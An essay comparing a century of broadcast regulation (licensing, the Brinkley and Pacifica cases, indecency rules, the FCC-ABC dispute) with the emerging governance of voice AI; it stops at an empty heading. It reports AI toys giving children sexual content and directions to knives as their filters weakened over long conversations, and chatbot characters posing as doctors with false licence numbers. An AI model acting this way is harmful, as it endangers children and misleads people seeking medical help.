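# What the regulation of spoken broadcasting teaches about governing voice AI

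## How broadcasters are regulated and how voice AI works

Broadcast regulation is the law on who may run a radio or television station and what the station is responsible for. In the United States it goes back to the Radio Act of 1927. Voice AI refers to AI systems that hold a spoken conversation in real time and generate both the words and the voice, such as a home assistant, an automated receptionist or a talking toy. A voice on the radio can give dangerous medical advice, abuse a guest, say obscene things where children can hear or pass for someone else's, and a synthetic voice can do much of the same harm. Regulators and courts have dealt with these problems on the radio for about a century, while the rules for conversational AI date mostly from 2025 and 2026. How much the older experience helps depends on the mechanics of each system.

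### From licence to sanction

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates broadcasting in the United States, Ofcom in the United Kingdom, and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) in Australia. The FCC has much less control over content than the other two, but all three follow roughly the same steps.

The first is a licence, which every broadcaster needs because frequencies are scarce. According to the FCC's manual for the public (2019), an American applicant obtains a construction permit, usually has three years to build the station, and then receives a licence for up to eight years. At renewal the FCC checks that the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations, and has not committed smaller ones that together show a pattern of abuse. In a public notice to stations, the FCC (2026) called licence holders "public trustees" of the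 airwaves rather than permanent owners.

The company that holds a station's licence, the licensee, is responsible for what the station airs, whoever is speaking, so a regulator never has to track down a caller or guest. In Britain, presenters and producers may put their own case to Ofcom, but any finding of a breach is against the broadcaster. American law ties responsibility to the power to choose what airs, and so makes an exception for advertisements by election candidates. Stations may not censor these advertisements and are therefore not liable for defamation in them.

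Broadcasters must also follow content rules, usually set out in a broadcasting code. Parliament requires Ofcom to write the British code, which covers the protection of under-18s, harm and offence, crime and hatred, religion, impartiality, elections and commercial references. According to ACMA's *Broadcasting industry codes of practice*, Australian trade bodies write their codes in consultation with ACMA, which then registers and monitors them and takes up complaints that stations fail to resolve. The United States has no general code. The First Amendment and section 326 of the Communications Act forbid the FCC to censor, leaving a short list of specific prohibitions. Stations may not air obscene material at any hour, or indecent material between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. They also may not knowingly broadcast a false report of a crime or catastrophe that foreseeably causes serious public harm, or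 deliberately falsify the news.

Ofcom can open an investigation on its own initiative, but much of the work starts with a listener's complaint. Under Ofcom's *Procedures for investigating breaches of content standards for television and radio* (2017), anyone may complain, normally within 20 working days of the broadcast, and should give the programme's title, channel, date and time. Ofcom prefers people to complain to the station first. Australians must do so if the complaint is about a code, and ACMA steps in only if the station doesn't reply or its reply doesn't satisfy them. The FCC asks for similar details in an indecency complaint, including what the speaker said. A recording helps but is optional.

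British stations have to supply the recordings themselves. Their licences require them to record all their output and to keep radio programmes for 42 days and television programmes for 60 or 90, depending on the channel. When Ofcom asks for a copy, the station has five working days to send it. Under *Code 10* of the CBAA, their trade association, Australian community stations that receive a complaint about a programme keep a recording of it for 60 days after the complaint arrives. The official who decides the case can therefore listen to what the person who complained heard, including any sneering or shouting.

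The finding takes longer. Ofcom aims to sort complaints within 15 working days, and considers how serious the matter is, including whether the harm is continuing or affects children. If a case goes forward, the broadcaster has ten working days to respond, receives a provisional view, and has ten more to contest it. A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision, and Ofcom publishes it. Ofcom aims to complete the investigation within 50 working days. Few complaints get this far, judging by ACMA's figures. ACMA's *Action on content complaints and investigations* (2026) reports that from April to June 2026 the regulator assessed 33 broadcasting matters, opened four investigations and finished one, which found a breach by an Adelaide television station over distressing material and privacy in a news programme. Investigations that closed in that quarter had taken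 4.7 months on average.

Most sanctions are mild. When Prime Television in Victoria broke the rules on election advertising in May 2025, it agreed to retrain its staff, using ACMA's report on the case as teaching material, and to send ACMA proof within 14 days. ACMA can go further by adding a condition to a licence or holding the station to a court-enforceable undertaking. Ofcom and the FCC can both fine a broadcaster or revoke its licence, although *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes that American appeal courts disagree on whether the FCC's system of fines is constitutional. The FCC can also renew a licence for a shorter term than usual or order a station to apply for renewal early.

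It used that last power against Disney's ABC stations in April 2026. ABC complied but objected that the order was an "effort to suppress free speech under the guise of bureaucratic process", as the law firm Wiley's *FCC Puts Broadcasters on Notice of Public Interest Expectations* quotes it. A regulator that can take away a station's right to broadcast has power over all of its speech, including speech that breaks no rule. Anyone who wants to copy licensing for AI would have to take that into account.

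Nearly everything in this cycle happens after the broadcast. In the United States, the Supreme Court observed in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978) that section 326 has historically barred the FCC from examining programmes before their release, but leaves it free to consider past programmes when it judges whether a licensee serves the public. A station can prevent harm during a broadcast, for instance by delaying a live programme by some seconds, but the regulator mostly can't. It relies on the licensee to remember while on air that its licence will come up for renewal.

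### How voice AI turns speech into a reply

Engineers build voice AI in two main ways, which differ most clearly in how they handle the sound of a voice rather than its words. That sound includes prosody, which is the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech. It also carries paralinguistic cues, which are everything a voice conveys beyond its words, such as emotion, apparent age or drunkenness.

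Suppose that a voice assistant asks a user how she is, and she answers "I'm fine", in tears.

The older design is a cascade of three parts. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, which reads "I'm fine." A text model, like the one behind a written chatbot, receives this text along with the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions, and writes a reply, perhaps "Glad to hear it! What shall we do today?" A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. Its prosody is based only on the written reply, so the sentence sounds cheerful. The recogniser left the crying out of the transcript, and no later part can recover it. Designers can add a separate program that classifies the speaker's emotion and inserts a note in the transcript, such as "the speaker is crying", but this works only for the cues that somebody thought to include.

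A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without needing written text as an intermediate step. It breaks the incoming sound into very short slices and represents each one as numbers, which can capture a tremor or a caught breath as well as the words. The model uses these numbers to generate a new series of sound units, which a decoder turns into a voice. If the speaker is crying, that can affect both the words of the reply ("You don't sound fine") and its delivery, which might be slower and softer.

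A speech-to-speech model receives the sound of a speaker's voice but may not use it when answering. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models with requests whose words were harmless and whose risk lay only in the sound, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech asking how to start a car and drive off. The leading models could usually identify the cue when asked about it directly, and they responded sensibly when it was written into the request. When the cue was only in the audio, they often answered as if it were not there. So a speech-to-speech model may well respond to a tearful "I'm fine" in much the same way as a cascade does, even though only the cascade has lost the information about the speaker's voice.

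The designs also differ in how they produce a reply. A cascade produces text before sound, so a second program can check the words before the user hears them. In practice, many systems start speaking before the whole reply is ready, to avoid an awkward pause, so the words have to be checked as they are generated. A speech-to-speech model produces the words and the delivery together. Some of these models also output text alongside the audio, which helps with checking the words. In either design, a text filter can't detect a threatening whisper or a flirtatious tone.

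### Where people talk to it

By late 2026 voice AI is an ordinary consumer product. Amazon's assistant Alexa+ comes free with a Prime subscription, and people can use it through Echo speakers and displays, tablets, an app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Amazon's new tablets offer hands-free live sessions with it, according to Keith (2026) in *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets*. Drivers use similar assistants to set the temperature or find somewhere to stop.

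In *AI-ready radio moves from channels to conversations*, the radio engineers Poor and Lazzarini expect listeners to "lean forward" and ask for what they want instead of sitting back and taking what a station gives them. They admit that the same prediction about smart speakers was premature, since owners mostly used them to play live radio. They think this time may be different because the new systems can hold a real dialogue.

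Voice AI on the telephone usually belongs to a business. In July 2026, for example, Zoom opened its AI receptionist to companies on any phone provider (Hale, 2026, *Zoom will let you add a fully AI receptionist at work*). The voice may be cloned from a person's. *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that records professional voice actors so that customers can clone their voices for phone agents. The actors read custom scripts, partly so that the clone will pronounce brand names correctly.

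People also talk to these systems for company. Wang and colleagues list everyday companionship among the uses of speech models, along with advice and help with decisions. A companion chatbot is an AI system designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with the user, and a warm, attentive voice is a large part of what its customers pay for.

Toys are the most troubling case so far. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 safety report. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) gives some of the results. Two of the toys, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous objects. The panda, a $120 stuffed animal, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives in a house. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as the conversation went on, so a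 short test in a shop would probably have missed the problem.

Synthetic voices have also reached licensed radio. AAP's *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh* describes how a Sydney station used an AI-generated host for a regular music show without telling its listeners. Under Australia's new commercial radio code, in force since July 2026, stations must disclose a synthetic voice that hosts a regular programme or reads the news. ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) calls this the first such provision in an Australian broadcasting code. The rule was easy to add because the station already had a licence, a code and a regulator, but that system does not cover voice AI in a product such as a toy panda.

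### Four questions

The gap between the panda and the radio station comes down to four questions, which apply to any case of harm by a voice.

The speaker is harder to identify with voice AI than on the radio, where a person chooses the words and a licensee answers for them. Nobody chooses the words a voice AI speaks. The company that trained the model, the business that put it on a phone line or into a toy, and the actor whose cloned voice is used all have some connection to those words, though the actor may never have heard them. Broadcasting law avoided this problem by using the licence to name one responsible party in advance, but a company needs no broadcasting licence to sell a talking toy. According to the FCC's manual, the agency generally does not regulate information provided over the internet.

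*Who else can hear?* A radio audience is large, and anyone in it can complain, including people the programme did not hurt. Rules about the time of day also assume a shared audience. The American limits on indecency rest on a guess about when children are listening, and so does the Australian requirement of special care from 8 to 9 a.m. and 3 to 4 p.m. on school days. A conversation with a voice AI often has one listener. If that listener is a six-year-old, the child is the only witness, and it took a consumer group's test of seven toys to find out what the panda would say. But a voice AI, unlike a radio station, receives its listener's voice. It could in principle respond to the actual child rather than the time of day, if its makers can close the gap that Wang and colleagues found.

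Everyone hears the same broadcast, and in Britain the station must keep a recording of it. Each conversation with a voice AI happens once, and the company may store the audio, a transcript or nothing. A cascade produces a transcript as a by-product, so a transcript is the easiest record to keep, but it captures some harms poorly. If a user says "I'm fine" while crying and the AI replies "Glad to hear it!", an investigator reading the transcript would see nothing wrong. Judging the exchange requires the audio, but storing it means keeping recordings of people crying at home. Broadcast archives don't raise this privacy problem because their recordings were already public.

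At a broadcast station, the presenter, the producer or the management can hear what is going out and stop it. No producer listens in on a voice AI. The user can interrupt it or switch it off, but only if they are old enough and well enough to see the need. Otherwise, software has to detect the harmful speech within a fraction of a second, or the user will hear it. The company can also change the model, and so change what the voice will say in every later conversation, which is a power no station manager had over a presenter.

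## Medical advice on Kansas radio and the power to refuse a licence

John R. Brinkley founded the radio station KFKB in Milford, Kansas, set its policy and presented its medical programme, so nobody at the station could stop him. He had bought his medical degree from a diploma mill and made his fortune by transplanting goat testicles into men, at first as a cure for impotence. The hospital where he operated advertised on KFKB.

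Brinkley called the programme the medical question box, and by 1930 it ran for half an hour three times a day. Listeners wrote in with their symptoms under code names, and Brinkley, who had never seen them, diagnosed them and prescribed treatment on air. The appeal judge Robb (1931), in *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission*, quoted two typical answers. Brinkley told a listener called Tillie that her operation had probably been unnecessary and that she should take Women's Tonic Nos. 50, 67 and 61 for three months. For "Sunflower State", of Dresden, Kansas, he first diagnosed gallstones, then changed this to kidney stones, and prescribed Nos. 80, 50 and 64 and a lot of water.

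Only druggists in Brinkley's own association sold the numbered remedies, and they paid a fee on each sale. On 1 April 1930 he prescribed for 44 people and sent 34 of them to buy his preparations. Over three months these fees made up $27,856 of the station's $37,901 income, and his hospital paid most of the rest.

In June 1930 the Federal Radio Commission, the forerunner of the FCC, voted three to two against renewing KFKB's licence. Its reasons appear in the printed record of the appeal, *KFKB Broadcasting Association v. Federal Radio Commission* (Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia, 1930). The commission found that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health and that Brinkley ran the station only in his own interest. It also objected that he was using a broadcasting licence for point-to-point communication, meaning messages to one particular person, in breach of a 1927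 international convention. It considered this breach enough to justify refusal, though Robb did not rely on it.

In 1930 the commission treated one adviser talking to one patient as an abuse of radio, and this is now the normal form of voice AI. But Brinkley got into trouble because everyone else could hear him too. The American Medical Association and other medical societies brought the charges, and doctors testified about his prescribing. If he had given the same advice by telephone, they would probably never have known what he was telling people.

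The two commissioners in the minority wanted to renew the licence on probation if Brinkley stopped prescribing on air. This would have dealt with the harm and left rural Kansas its weather reports, livestock prices and Bible talks. KFKB similarly argued in its appeal that the question box took up about a tenth of its airtime, and that refusing the licence also removed the 80% of its programmes that nobody disputed. The minority's remedy would suit software fairly well, because a company can tell a voice assistant to stop recommending medicines and leave its other functions alone, although this works only if the model reliably follows the instruction.

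KFKB also complained about the hearing. It said it had received 15 days' notice instead of the usual 20, and that the commission had dropped a charge of straying from its frequency only after the station had paid an engineer to refute it. The commissioner who presided over the hearing voted to renew the licence. Two of the three who voted to refuse had missed the closing argument and most of the testimony.

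### What the court counted as censorship

The Radio Act forbade the commission to censor, and KFKB argued that refusing a licence because of a programme was a form of censorship. The appeal court disagreed in February 1931. Robb reasoned that because frequencies are limited, somebody has to choose among the applicants and consider the "character and quality of the service" each will provide. The best evidence of what an existing station will do is what it has already done, and Robb quoted Matthew's gospel in support: "by their fruits ye shall know them." He took censorship to mean examining a programme before its release. The commission had examined nothing in advance and had only taken note of KFKB's past conduct, which he wrote "is not censorship."

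The burden of proof also helped the commission. KFKB had to show that renewal would serve the public, and the court would overturn the commission's findings of fact only if they were plainly against the evidence. The judges did not decide for themselves whether Brinkley's tonics hurt anyone. Radio Doings, a magazine of the time, took the ruling to mean that the commission should step in whenever a station's advertising went beyond certain limits in amount or character.

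Four months later the US Supreme Court considered a similar penalty against a newspaper and reached the opposite result. *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting gangsters, in articles full of antisemitic abuse. A state court had judged the paper's past issues malicious and scandalous, and had forbidden the publisher, Jay Near, to produce any more like them. Nobody had inspected the articles before they appeared. The justices ruled by five votes to four that suppressing future issues because of past ones was still "the essence of censorship". The officials could sue Near for libel instead.

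Minnesota also acted after publication, so timing alone can't explain why Brinkley lost and Near won. The radio frequency must explain the difference.

The case of the preacher Robert Shuler tested that difference. *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (Groner, 1932) records that his church held the licence for the Los Angeles station KGEF, but that the commission found he owned and dominated the station. Shuler used it to attack city officials and organisations, according to *"Fighting Bob" Shuler and KGEF* (Orbison, 1975). He also attacked Catholics and Jews, and once announced that he would reveal damaging information about an unnamed man unless he received $100, which led several people to pay. The commission refused to renew the licence in 1931, and the appeal court upheld the refusal. The judges held that Shuler could go on criticising officials as freely as before,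 and answer for any slander in court, but that he had no right to keep using the radio to do it.

I find it easy to see why a regulator would want to stop Brinkley, whose advice could make people ill.

Shuler's case is harder because he attacked the government, among others. The same phrase, "public interest", gave regulators enough grounds to silence both men.

### Scarce frequencies

The case for treating radio differently from print comes from the 1920s. According to the Federal Judicial Center, a court and then the attorney general concluded that the secretary of commerce had no authority to impose his own conditions on stations. Broadcasters could then ignore his limits on frequency, power and hours, and their signals interfered with one another. Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927. Unlike two newspapers sold on the same street, two stations on one frequency can make each other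 inaudible, so somebody has to decide who broadcasts.

The Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had aired an attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply. The justices upheld the FCC rules that entitled him to it. They reasoned that because more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, nobody can have the same right to broadcast as to speak or print, and that the government may require the broadcasters it licenses to share their frequencies with others.

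The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked the scarcity argument in 1959. He pointed out that paper and land are scarce too, and that the market allocates them without an official judging what people print. Owners of frequencies could sue over interference just as landowners sue over trespass. Frequencies still need to be allocated, but Coase's objection weakens the argument that this need justifies judging programmes. Defenders of regulation can reply that American broadcasters received their frequencies free and owe the public something in return.

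Neither argument works for voice AI, because chatbots don't interfere with one another and the maker of a talking toy doesn't receive a free frequency from the state. Chips and electricity are scarce, but AI companies buy them, much as newspapers buy paper. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court declined to apply the scarcity argument to the internet. An American licence for AI speech would need another basis, such as the danger of the product. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, *Near* would be a more relevant precedent than *Red Lion*.

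### The licence as a means of pressure

A regulator with discretion over licences can use it against a government's critics. The most recent example is the FCC's early review of ABC's eight stations. The dispute began before the order of April 2026. In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In its complaint to the court, ABC (2026) quotes Carr as saying that companies could take action on Kimmel "or there is going to be additional work for the ...". ABC suspended the show for a time, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

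On 27 April 2026 President Trump called for Kimmel's dismissal. The next day the FCC ordered ABC stations to apply within 30 days for licence renewals that were not due until October 2028, as Butts (2026) reports in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*. The FCC had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). The order, *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (FCC, 2026), is three paragraphs long and cites possible unlawful discrimination without describing any.

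The FCC set out its defence in *Defendants’ Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026). It had begun investigating Disney's diversity policies in March 2025, months before the row over Kimmel, and considered Disney's answers inadequate. Its rules allow it to demand an early renewal application when an investigation requires one. The stations could stay on air during the review and any appeal. The FCC maintained that Carr was talking about the discrimination inquiry, not Kimmel, when he told a reporter, "If you didn't take us seriously, now you should". It also quoted *Red Lion*: "No one has a First Amendment right to a license". Carr had made the broader case in a television interview in July, reported by Noveck (2026) in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*. He said broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people", accepting public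 duties in exchange for free airwaves.

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan of the federal district court in Washington blocked the early review, finding that ABC would probably succeed in showing retaliation for its speech. She found that Trump had called eleven times in two years for ABC to lose its licences, as NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) recounts, and that Disney had responded to every query in the diversity investigation. Raw Story's *'Not a close case'* (2026) reports that she doubted the FCC's explanation because the order did not specify what was wrong with Disney's answers, the explanation came weeks later, and the agency had other ways to investigate.

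She also rejected the argument that ABC had suffered no harm because it still had its licences. The review could last two to five years, and the network was already changing its programmes. It had streamed a presidential address it would otherwise have left out, and *The View*, a talk show, had stopped inviting candidates for office. The injunction is preliminary and covers only the early renewals, because AliKhan refused ABC's request for a wider ban on threats. The FCC says it will appeal, as Butts reports. ABC could afford to sue, but it still spent seven months under the order before a judge stopped it.

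An agency that licensed voice assistants could put the same pressure on companies over how their assistants answer questions about the president, and a company that gave in would have to change only one model.

### Across the Mexican border

Brinkley still reached American listeners after losing KFKB. By 1932 he was broadcasting from Villa Acuña, Mexico, just across the Rio Grande, on a station called XER. Its 50-kilowatt transmitter had ten times KFKB's power. The Mexican authorities closed XER in 1933, but he later returned to the air there with another station, XERA.

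Brinkley could speak from a studio in the United States and send the programme to his Mexican transmitter by telephone line. Congress had no power over the transmitter, so it regulated the connection. A provision of the Communications Act of 1934, popularly called the Brinkley Act, requires an FCC permit to send programmes from an American studio to a foreign station that Americans can regularly receive. XERA nevertheless stayed on air until Mexico closed it in 1941, after the countries of North America had agreed on how to share frequencies.

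A chatbot on a foreign server resembles XER fairly closely. US officials can't inspect the server, but they can act against the American businesses that connect the chatbot to customers, such as an app store, a payment company or a toy importer. The foreign government can shut the chatbot down if it wants to.

The comparison does not hold for models that people can download. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model without an internet connection. Mexico could close XERA because the station had one transmitter in a known place. Nobody can recall every copy of a downloaded model, and its user may be the only person who ever hears it. Border stations also drowned out other countries' broadcasts, which gave governments a shared reason to negotiate, whereas a model running on a home computer causes no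 such interference. But many people will use these models inside products, and a company that sells a toy panda running on downloaded weights in American shops is as easy to find as any other toy company.

### Licensing the adviser

The Kansas medical board revoked Brinkley's licence to practise medicine in 1930, separately from the dispute over his station's licence. State laws on AI health advice follow the board's approach by regulating who may claim to be a professional or do a professional's work. Unlike broadcast licensing, these laws can be justified without appealing to the scarcity of radio frequencies.

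California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies the state's protection of medical titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their systems and advertising may not use terms, letters or phrases that falsely suggest a licensed person is giving the advice. The boards that oversee the health professions can enforce the law, and each prohibited use is a separate violation. The law does not stop software from giving medical advice or require the advice to be correct, even though voice models answer medical questions less accurately in audio than in text. It also concentrates on words, so a synthetic voice with the calm, unhurried manner of a family doctor could suggest medical training without using any forbidden term.

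Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for mental health. Its law prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions on its own or detect clients' emotions. The last restriction is awkward for voice AI, because an Illinois therapist may not use a speech-to-speech model to notice that a client who says "I'm fine" sounds tearful. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

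Other states have followed. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a list on an app maker's website, counts six states with laws aimed at such chatbots, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine. Many states have separate laws on companion chatbots. California is on neither list. In September, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported that a bill there by Senator Steve Padilla would bar AI from practising psychotherapy but allow it to support clinicians.

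In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a role-playing site, over characters that posed as licensed doctors. A false Pennsylvania medical licence number is a key part of its case. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter then tried other services, choosing a ready-made character or, where necessary, describing a doctor for the service to create. Characters on five sites, including Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false licence numbers when prompted. The companies might answer that the reporter asked for a role-play, but someone with real symptoms could ask for the same thing and believe the result.

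Laws about titles and therapy would still miss much of what Brinkley did. A voice assistant that diagnosed kidney stones from a two-sentence description and recommended its maker's own tablets could comply with AB 489 if it never posed as a doctor. The Illinois law would not apply, because kidney stones are not a mental health problem. The Federal Radio Commission had objected both to the diagnosis of unseen patients and to the station owner's financial interest. Consumer-protection or product-liability law might cover both now, but somebody would first have to find out what the assistant had said.

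## Indecent speech on the radio and on the telephone

Scarce frequencies can't justify rules for a chatbot, but American courts have had other reasons for treating radio differently. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court let the FCC act against swearing on an afternoon programme because radio enters the home without warning and small children can listen to it. In 1989 the court refused to extend this reasoning to recorded sex messages on the telephone, which people heard only if they dialled a number. An adult who opens a voice AI app is much like the caller, while a family with a smart speaker in the kitchen is more like the radio audience.

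### A monologue at two in the afternoon

The comedian George Carlin recorded "Filthy Words", a 12-minute routine, in front of an audience in a California theatre. He named seven words that nobody could say on the public airwaves and then repeated them in many different expressions. WBAI, a New York station owned by the Pacifica Foundation, played the recording at about 2 p.m. on Tuesday, 30 October 1973, during a programme about attitudes to language. Just before playing it, the station warned listeners that some might find the language offensive.

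A few weeks later a man wrote to the FCC that he had heard the broadcast while driving with his young son. He said he could perhaps understand selling the record for private use, but not playing it on airwaves "that, supposedly, you control". Pacifica compared Carlin to Mark Twain and told the FCC that it knew of no other complaint. In February 1975 the FCC upheld the man's complaint. It imposed no penalty but put its decision in WBAI's licence file, where it could count against the station if more complaints arrived.

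American law distinguishes indecent speech from obscene speech. To be obscene, material must appeal to a sexual interest and meet other requirements, and the government can ban it outright. Indecent speech is milder, and adults have a constitutional right to it. The FCC defined it as language that describes sexual or excretory activities or organs in a way that is patently offensive by the broadcasting standards of the time, at hours when children may well be listening.

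The time of the broadcast was therefore part of the offence. The FCC took this idea from the law of nuisance, which usually requires an activity to move rather than forbidding it. The agency suggested that an offensive programme with some artistic value might be acceptable late in the evening, after a warning. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, borrowed an earlier judge's comparison of a nuisance to "a pig in the parlor instead of the barnyard".

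The justices sided with the FCC by five votes to four. Stevens wrote that indecent radio intrudes on people at home, where their right to be left alone outweighs the intruder's rights. He also pointed out that children too young to read can understand a broadcast. A bookshop can refuse to sell a book to a child, but a station, as Justice Lewis Powell added, can't reach willing adults without reaching children too. The last of the FCC's four reasons was that frequencies are scarce, but Stevens did not rely on it.

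Stevens also argued that words like Carlin's have little value and so deserve less protection, but only two other justices joined him. Powell, whose vote Stevens needed, objected that judges should not rank lawful speech by its worth. The ruling therefore depends on how radio reaches people, which makes it easier to compare radio with other technologies.

WBAI had warned its listeners, but Stevens reasoned that this was not enough because radio listeners tune in and out all the time, and anyone who switches on halfway through has missed the warning. A book can carry a warning on its cover and a cinema can put one above the door, but a station's spoken warning reaches only the people listening at that moment. Stevens also rejected the argument that an offended listener can switch off, which he compared to telling the victim of an assault "to run away after the first blow".

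He limited the ruling, which did not cover "a two-way radio conversation between a cab driver and a dispatcher" and left open whether a station could be punished for an occasional swear word. Conversations with voice AI are also two-way, so *Pacifica* may not apply to them.

### Brennan and the off switch

Justice William Brennan, who dissented, thought that anyone who turns on a radio has chosen to take part in a public discussion, if only as a listener. The court had earlier protected a man who wore a jacket with a four-letter slogan against the draft in a Los Angeles courthouse, where passers-by could look away. In Brennan's view, a radio listener could similarly change the station or switch off. He accepted that the listener might suffer a moment's discomfort first, but thought that letting other people hear the programme mattered more.

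He preferred the solution in a 1970 case about lewd advertisements sent by post. A householder could order an advertiser to stop sending them, and everyone who wanted the advertisements still received them. In *Pacifica*, the government made that choice for all households.

Brennan also disputed the argument about children. Carlin's routine wasn't erotic, so it wasn't obscene even by the stricter standard that applies to minors, and the court had never before let the government keep such material from them. Some parents might want their children to hear Carlin make fun of the taboo. And if the presence of children was reason enough, Brennan saw nothing to stop the FCC from taking Shakespeare, Chaucer and parts of the Bible off the air.

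Brennan's dissent is convincing about adults, who lose very little by hearing a rude word before they change the station. It is weaker about a six-year-old alone with a radio, who may not want to switch it off. His preference for letting each household decide was hard to carry out in 1978, because a station sent the same signal to everyone. A company that sells voice AI can give each household its own settings.

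### Callers who paid to listen

In 1983 Sable Communications of Los Angeles began offering recorded sexual messages by telephone, a service known as dial-a-porn. Callers paid a special fee, which the telephone company collected and shared with Sable. A typical message lasted between 30 seconds and two minutes, and up to 50,000 people an hour could call a single number. In New York City, one service received six to seven million calls a month in the six months ending in April 1985.

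Congress responded in 1983 by making it a crime to provide indecent messages to anyone under 18, and told the FCC to work out how companies could screen out children. The FCC needed three attempts, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989). Under the first rules, a company was safe from prosecution if it operated only between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m., Eastern time, or took payment by credit card before it played the message. An appeals court struck down the time limit in 1984. The limit stopped adults from calling during the day but still let teenagers call at night.

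The FCC then replaced the time limit with a requirement that callers give an access code or a credit card number before hearing anything. To get a code, a customer applied in writing, and the company posted it after confirming that the applicant was at least 18. The appeal court sent these rules back too, because the FCC had not properly considered equipment that would block the calls from a household's telephone. In 1987 the FCC kept cards and codes and added scrambling, in which the company garbled the message and sold only adults the device to unscramble it. The appeal court accepted this version in January 1988.

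Three months later Congress banned indecent commercial telephone messages for adults as well as children. Sable sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that ban, although a majority upheld a separate ban on obscene messages. Justice Byron White found two important differences from *Pacifica*. The FCC had only wanted to move Carlin to a later hour, whereas Congress had outlawed the messages altogether. He also wrote that "[p]lacing a telephone call is not the same as turning on a radio", because the caller looks for the message, pays for it and is not surprised to hear it.

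The only remaining ground was the protection of children. White agreed that this was a compelling aim, but held that the government must pursue it by the least restrictive means. He wrote that Congress was burning the house to roast the pig, a phrase from a 1957 case about a law that had kept adults from reading anything unfit for children. Brennan had used the same phrase against the *Pacifica* majority.

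The government argued that enterprising youngsters would get round the codes and cards. White replied that the government had no evidence for this, since nobody had tried the rules for long enough to find out. A federal prosecutor had told a congressional hearing that the codes were not foolproof but would almost eliminate calls from minors. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but pointed out that it involved a value judgment. People could accept the prosecutor's evidence and still disagree about whether the codes were good enough, because some children would still get through. Scalia thought that how many children are too many depends partly on how bad the material is.

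His point applies to voice AI filters, none of which is perfect. A failure rate that parents would tolerate for swearing may be far too high for explicit sexual talk with a small child.

Later in 1989, Congress passed a replacement law that required telephone companies that billed for these messages to block them by default, unless an adult subscriber had asked for them in writing. Dial-a-porn companies challenged the law before the U.S. Court of Appeals and lost.

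### A standard that changed after the broadcast

Access codes are useful only if a company knows which speech needs them. The FCC judges indecency by context, so broadcasters have often found it hard to predict what counts as indecent. The FCC brought no indecency cases between 1978 and 1987. It then adopted a broader approach, which later led to Howard Stern's fines. It still treated a single passing swear word more leniently than repeated ones, and its 2001 guidance confirmed this.

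At music awards shows that Fox broadcast in 2002 and 2003, the singer Cher and the television personality Nicole Richie swore in unscripted remarks. In February 2003, ABC's police drama *NYPD Blue* showed a woman's bare buttocks for about seven seconds. A year later, in a case about a remark by the singer Bono on another channel, the FCC announced that even one use of the F-word could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, nearly $1.24 million in all, and found against Fox without fining it.

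The U.S. Supreme Court set aside both findings in *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, especially when it deals with speech, and that neither network had received any. The FCC had once described 30 seconds of bare buttocks as "very brief" and taken no action. Although the FCC had not fined Fox, Kennedy thought the order could still harm the network, because the FCC had the power to count the finding against it in future and the published criticism could damage its reputation. The broadcasters also asked the court to overrule *Pacifica*, arguing that audiences now had many other media. Kennedy declined to consider this, so *Pacifica* remains the law.

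Makers of voice AI would have more trouble with a standard like the FCC's than broadcasters do. ABC's lawyers could watch *NYPD Blue* before it aired, and only live remarks such as Cher's were a surprise to the network. Everything a voice AI says is unscripted, and a model that talks to millions of people will probably say something indecent eventually. It therefore matters greatly whether the law punishes a single lapse or only a pattern of them.

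A regulator could give fair notice by publishing a set of test conversations and the failure rate it will accept. Companies could then test their products against that standard before selling them. The test conversations would have to be long, because the toy panda and bunny in the 2026 tests became less reliable as conversations went on.

### Proof of age

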